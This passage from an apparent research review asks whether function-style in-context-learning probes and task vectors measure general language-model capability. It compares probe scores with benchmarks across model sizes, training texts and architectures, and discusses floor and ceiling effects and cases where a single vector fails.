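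The best evidence for separate abilities is a change that improves performance on one group of tasks and harms it on another, because a single ability would normally move both in the same direction. HAPAX training has this effect. Şahin and colleagues published their models' scores on all nineteen tasks that Sabry and Belz used, so we can calculate that composite for those models. The table shows the averages, with five demonstrations per prompt and no target exclusion.

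| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten word-list tasks | 48.0% | 24.8% |
| Nine other tasks | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| All nineteen | 37.5% | 26.0% |

The HAPAX model's composite score is much lower entirely because of the word lists. It is slightly ahead on the other nine tasks, and it could easily have had the higher average if the suite had contained more grammar tasks and fewer lists.

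The division between extractive and abstractive tasks doesn't fully capture this difference. "Capitalize" is classified as abstractive, but its answer repeats most of the query, and the HAPAX model scored 59.0% on it, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary model. On "capitalize first letter", where the answer is probably a single letter, the HAPAX model scored 66.8%, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary model. For a suite like this one, it would be more informative to report separate averages for tasks where the answer repeats a word from the query and tasks where the model has to produce something else.

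## Do the scores say anything about general capability?

Scores on function-style probes would be a sign of general capability if models that did well on them also did well on other tests, by more than their size alone would predict. Larger models are better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate to some extent across models of different sizes. The tests also need to be neither too easy nor too hard for the models being compared, because a test can't distinguish between two models that both fail it or both get full marks.

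### Probes and benchmarks on the same twelve models

Sabry and Belz ran their twelve models on the nineteen probes and on fourteen standard benchmarks. The benchmarks include MMLU, the math word problems of GSM8K, and LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The table shows the average benchmark score, followed by the composite score on the probes.

| Training text | 0.13 billion weights | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
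|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 22.7 and 5.3 | 23.6 and 9.6 | 24.2 and 20.0 |
| Forward copy | 21.9 and 4.1 | 23.9 and 7.8 | 23.9 and 15.2 |
| Backward copy | 22.5 and 3.8 | 22.8 and 8.4 | 23.6 and 14.7 |
| Mixed copy | 22.4 and 5.2 | 23.3 and 10.4 | 24.3 and 14.9 |

Across all twelve models, average probe score and average benchmark score have a correlation of 0.85, but most of this comes from model size. If we subtract the average for each model size from both scores, the correlation falls to 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. These data therefore give no good reason to expect that, among models of the same size, the one with the better probe score will have the better benchmark score.

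At 1 billion weights, the four kinds of training text differ by 5.3 points on the probes and by only 0.7 on the benchmarks. Sabry and Belz think the probes detect a real difference that the benchmarks miss. They suggest that many of the benchmarks depend on stored knowledge, which larger models may retrieve mostly outside the attention heads. They did not test this hypothesis.

The other explanation is that the benchmarks were too hard for these models to score much above guessing. Ten of the fourteen are multiple-choice or yes-no tests. A model that guessed on those ten and scored zero on the other four, where it has to write its own answer, would average 22.5%. The smallest natural-text model scored 22.7% and the largest 24.2%, so even the largest was less than two points above guessing. The largest model scored 1.7% on GSM8K, 25.2% on GPQA (where guessing gives 25%), and 18.2% on ARC-Challenge,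 below chance.

The contrast between 5.3 points and 0.7 also arises partly because probe scores vary more than benchmark scores. Going from 0.13 to 1 billion weights raised the natural-text model's probe score by 14.7 points but its benchmark score by only 1.5. At the largest size, its lead over the average copy-trained model was about a third of that gain on the probes and about a fifth on the benchmarks. The second fraction is very uncertain because the benchmark lead is only 0.3 points.

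The largest natural-text model is probably slightly better in general than the three copy-trained models, but the average over fourteen benchmarks doesn't show this. The difference is clearer on the six benchmarks where the natural-text model scored more than two points above guessing. It beat all three copy-trained models on four of those six. On LAMBADA, for example, it scored 13.2%, and the others scored between 12.0% and 12.2%. It also had the lowest perplexity, at 14.1 compared with 14.9 for each of the others.

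But the probes seem to measure something different from that general advantage, probably the ability to reproduce the beginning of the query. That ability accounts for most of the gap between the training texts. The natural-text model's lead on perplexity and LAMBADA was largest at the smaller sizes. At 0.13 billion weights, its perplexity was 21.8, compared with about 26 for the others, yet its probe score was almost the same as the mixed-copy model's. It led on the probes only at 1 billion weights, when its lead on the other two measures was shrinking.

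### The floor depends on more than model size

Small models can score above chance on standard benchmarks. Kapl and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 360 million weights that scored 54.7% across nine multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would average about 34%. On MMLU, it scored 34.7%, compared with 27.7% for Sabry and Belz's much larger natural-text model.

The smaller model was trained on about 210 billion tokens, roughly ten times as many, mostly from educational web pages. The scoring may also have helped, because Kapl and colleagues compared the probabilities of the written-out answers, with corrections such as dividing by length, instead of asking for an option letter. A tester whose models score near the floor can therefore try more sensitive scoring before concluding that the benchmarks are useless at that size.

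### When the tasks become too easy

Stronger models have the opposite problem. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tested Llama-7B, a Meta model from early 2023, on familiar mappings with ten demonstrations. It then mixed each mapping with its reverse, so a prompt might contain "a → A", "B → b" and "c → C" and end with "D". The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
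|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 | 100 | 80 |
| Present to past tense | 98 | 99 | 52 |
| English to French | 83 | 82 | 54 |

On the first three tasks, newer models have almost no room to beat a small model from 2023. The easier tasks in suites like Todd and colleagues' therefore can't distinguish between the strong models of 2025 and 2026. The alphabetical and spelling tasks leave more room, at least for models that have to answer immediately. They test something different when a model writes out its working first, because it can then spell the words and sort them step by step.

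Near-perfect scores also don't guarantee success on a slightly harder version of the same task. Llama-7B could change verbs from present to past tense and back, but it was right only about half the time when a prompt mixed the two directions. A model that always converted in the same direction would do about as well. The mixed prompts had fewer demonstrations of each direction, which may explain some of the drop.

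Two models can also get nearly the same score, well below 100%, and still differ greatly on a related task. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, compared GPT-J, released in 2021, with Qwen3-4B, released in 2025. On the antonym data of Todd and colleagues, GPT-J scored 64.5% and Qwen3-4B scored 65.1%, a negligible difference with 210 test words. Since only one opposite per word counts as correct, the highest realistic score may be well below 100%.

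The two models then had to find which part of a sentence a negation applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", that part is "call customer service often". GPT-J scored 56.9% and Qwen3-4B scored 76.0% when they had to copy out that part, but 22.6% and 69.8% when they had to repeat the whole sentence with brackets around it. Both scored zero when they had to mark every token with a 0 or a 1. The antonym task did not reveal the 47-point gap on the bracket task, and marking tokens was so hard that it also made the two models look equal.

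### From forty tasks to three thousand

Results from small suites may also fail to generalize because the tasks are so alike. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a collection of 3,096 tasks, each with at least 30 input-output pairs. They started from Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers, and used two Qwen models to filter the instructions and write new pairs. The tasks range from sorting items into categories to rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole.

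Researchers tested whether one internal vector can replace the demonstrations, as it often can on simpler tasks. They gave Llama-3-8B seven demonstrations, recorded its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and inserted that state into a prompt with no demonstrations. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 10. Layer 15 worked best, but the average correctness grade there was still below 3.

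A single vector worked well for some tasks, such as translating a sentence into French or labeling a headline as sports. It failed on others that the model could do with demonstrations. With demonstrations, the model categorized "Banana, Pen, Shark" as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal. With only the vector, it listed the same three words in different orders.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that complex tasks need several vectors. They tested this by having the model turn descriptions of cars into short records with a color, a city and a model name. Inserting a single vector at the start left the average probability of the right token, over the three field names and three values, at 17%. Inserting a separate vector at each step, taken from the matching place in a demonstration, raised the average to 72%.

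Part of that gain is weak evidence, because the field names are the same in every record and a vector taken from just before "color" may only make the model write "color" next. The values are better evidence because they differ from record to record. The probability of the right color rose from 2% to 61%, and the probability of the right city rose from 55% to 93%. The study covers only one model, and the car experiment covers only one kind of record.

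*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a mathematical reason why one vector might not be enough. In its theory, which it develops for simplified transformers, an inserted vector acts like a single demonstration. The mapping from input to output is then a matrix of rank one, W = abᵀ, and everything it produces is a multiple of the vector a. Suppose the task is to turn x into y and also y into x:

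Wx = y and Wy = x

Both x and y must be multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. Such a vector can therefore handle a two-way task only if the output equals the input or its negative.

Llama-7B's results broadly fit this. With one vector and no demonstrations, its accuracy on the mixed tasks was 55% for letter case, 33% for the past tense and 35% for French. It was much higher on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), which roughly correspond to the two exceptions. So one vector represents the task for many simple mappings, but not for every task that a model can learn from demonstrations.

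### Combining rules

Most function-style probes test one rule at a time, but models learn to combine rules much later than they learn to apply single ones. Yang and colleagues showed this delay by testing checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with made-up words. In their test, copying the closest demonstration gives a wrong answer.

Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the model's preference between the copied and the correct answer began to depend more on the question than on the closest demonstration. The model didn't beat chance at choosing among four answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't write the answer without options until about 3.6 trillion. It had learned the parts of the task much earlier, including how to recover each ending and produce combinations that the prompt had already shown. A suite that tested only those parts would have suggested that the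 model could do the whole task hundreds of billions of tokens before it actually could.

Yang and colleagues examined sixteen series of checkpoints. Four finished clearly above chance, one partly met their criterion and eleven stayed below it.

They also checked whether training a model to pass the test improves anything else. They continued to train SmolLM2-1.7B, replacing 3% of the text with documents that define endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, the model went from almost never writing the right combination to writing it 56% of the time, and by the end it was nearly always right. Its loss on ordinary text changed by less than 0.001.

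Training five larger models on such documents brought all of them close to full marks. But none of them improved on both of two other tests of combining rules, and two models got worse at SCAN, in which the model translates commands into sequences of actions. So even if a probe's scores predict other abilities among models that haven't practiced it, they can stop doing so once developers train on similar material.

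Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect when they fine-tuned the same SmolLM2 model on a different kind of exercise, each containing a definition of a label or rule and a question about it. Accuracy at classifying text with made-up labels rose by 17.6 points on one dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third. Performance on the word-ending test did not change, even though that test also involves following definitions in the prompt, and scores on some tests of reasoning about relations fell by a few points. This is strong evidence against treating a score on any single test as a measure of in-context learning as a whole.

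### Changing how a model uses its layers

Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens and compared them on both small tasks and broader tests. The first was an ordinary 3-billion-weight model with 36 layers. The second started with 4 layers and grew to 36 during training by repeatedly duplicating some of them, which reduced the training computation by about a quarter. The third, a looped model, had 28 different layers but ran eight of them twice.

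Their small-task score covers nineteen tasks, eleven of them from Todd and colleagues' suite, and gives partial credit for overlapping words. The grown model finished ahead of the ordinary one, and the looped model finished about level with it. The grown model also beat the ordinary one on the broader tests. It averaged 62.9% against 61.3% on the nine multiple-choice benchmarks, and its lead on GSM8K reached about 7 points with eight demonstrations.

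The looped model is harder to judge. It scored 60.5% on the multiple-choice benchmarks, slightly below the ordinary model. On GSM8K it scored higher than the ordinary model at every number of demonstrations, though only just with eight. A tester who relied on the small tasks would have missed that advantage. Each model was also trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

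In a separate experiment, much smaller models learned to label images of handwritten characters. During training, they could either remember each character's label or find it in the prompt. Kapl and colleagues found that grown and looped models were better than an ordinary 12-layer model at using labels in the prompt, but worse at recalling labels from training. General capability requires both, so a model with a higher score for in-context learning can be worse at other things.

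### Rules that need many examples

Accuracy on many of Todd and colleagues' tasks leveled off after a few demonstrations, probably because the rules are so simple. *MIR-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can infer more complicated patterns from 4 to 2,048 examples. It was difficult even for the best of the fifteen models tested, but those models date from early 2025 or before and are well behind current ones.

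Part of *MIR-Bench* focuses on problems that require many examples. The paper looked at problem type and difficulty but found no clear rule for predicting which problems these are. This makes it risky to generalize from a 10-shot test of simple rules. A model could find an easy rule from ten examples and still be poor at combining evidence from a thousand.

### Familiar rules in unfamiliar forms

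A model can also do well on a probe because the sequence it uses is familiar. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding rule was the same.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used letter-string analogies, which ask, for example, what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". They then reordered the alphabet, so that the model had to work out the next letter from the new order. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less robust and general than human analogical reasoning.

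Some of the wrong answers followed a simpler rule than the intended one. One such rule, described in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), is to replace the last letter with a fixed character. In the analogy above, this would turn "ijk" into "ijd" instead of "ijl". That answer fits the example in the prompt, so the model did use the example.

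Webb and colleagues replied in 2025 that models did better on reordered alphabets when they could run computer code. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty was keeping track of an unfamiliar order rather than understanding the analogy. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since people managed without code. But it shows that reordering the alphabet adds work as well as removing familiarity. The model has to find "k" in a list and read off the next letter, instead of recalling that "l" follows "k" as it can in the normal alphabet.

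The same applies to the "next item" probe. A tester could list the weekdays in a new order at the top of the prompt and give examples that follow that order. If accuracy fell, the tester could ask the model directly which day follows Monday in the new list, to check whether the lookup was the problem.

### What the probes are good for

Most of these objections apply to using the probes to rank models, which isn't what their designers built them for. Todd and colleagues were studying how a model represents a task, so they needed simple rules with answers that a program could check. Tikhonov and colleagues' broader collection includes many tasks with no single right answer, so they had to rely on another model's grades, which can be biased.

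Some findings about mechanisms have held up in new models. Kapl and colleagues confirmed Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, while induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference. This was true in all three of their 3-billion-weight models, even though the models use their layers differently. But they tested the models on similar small tasks, so the finding extends to other models but not necessarily to other kinds of task.

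Yanaka and Yamamoto tried function vectors on new tasks. When the task was to pick out the negating word in a real sentence, adding the vector restored roughly 80–90% of the answers that the models got right with demonstrations. When the task was to identify the part of the sentence that the negation applies to, it restored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

The probes are also useful for comparing training runs, especially early ones. If the score on a single task, such as "capitalize", falls sharply after a change in the training text, a developer knows what to investigate, but a fall of 0.3 points in a benchmark average gives almost no clue.
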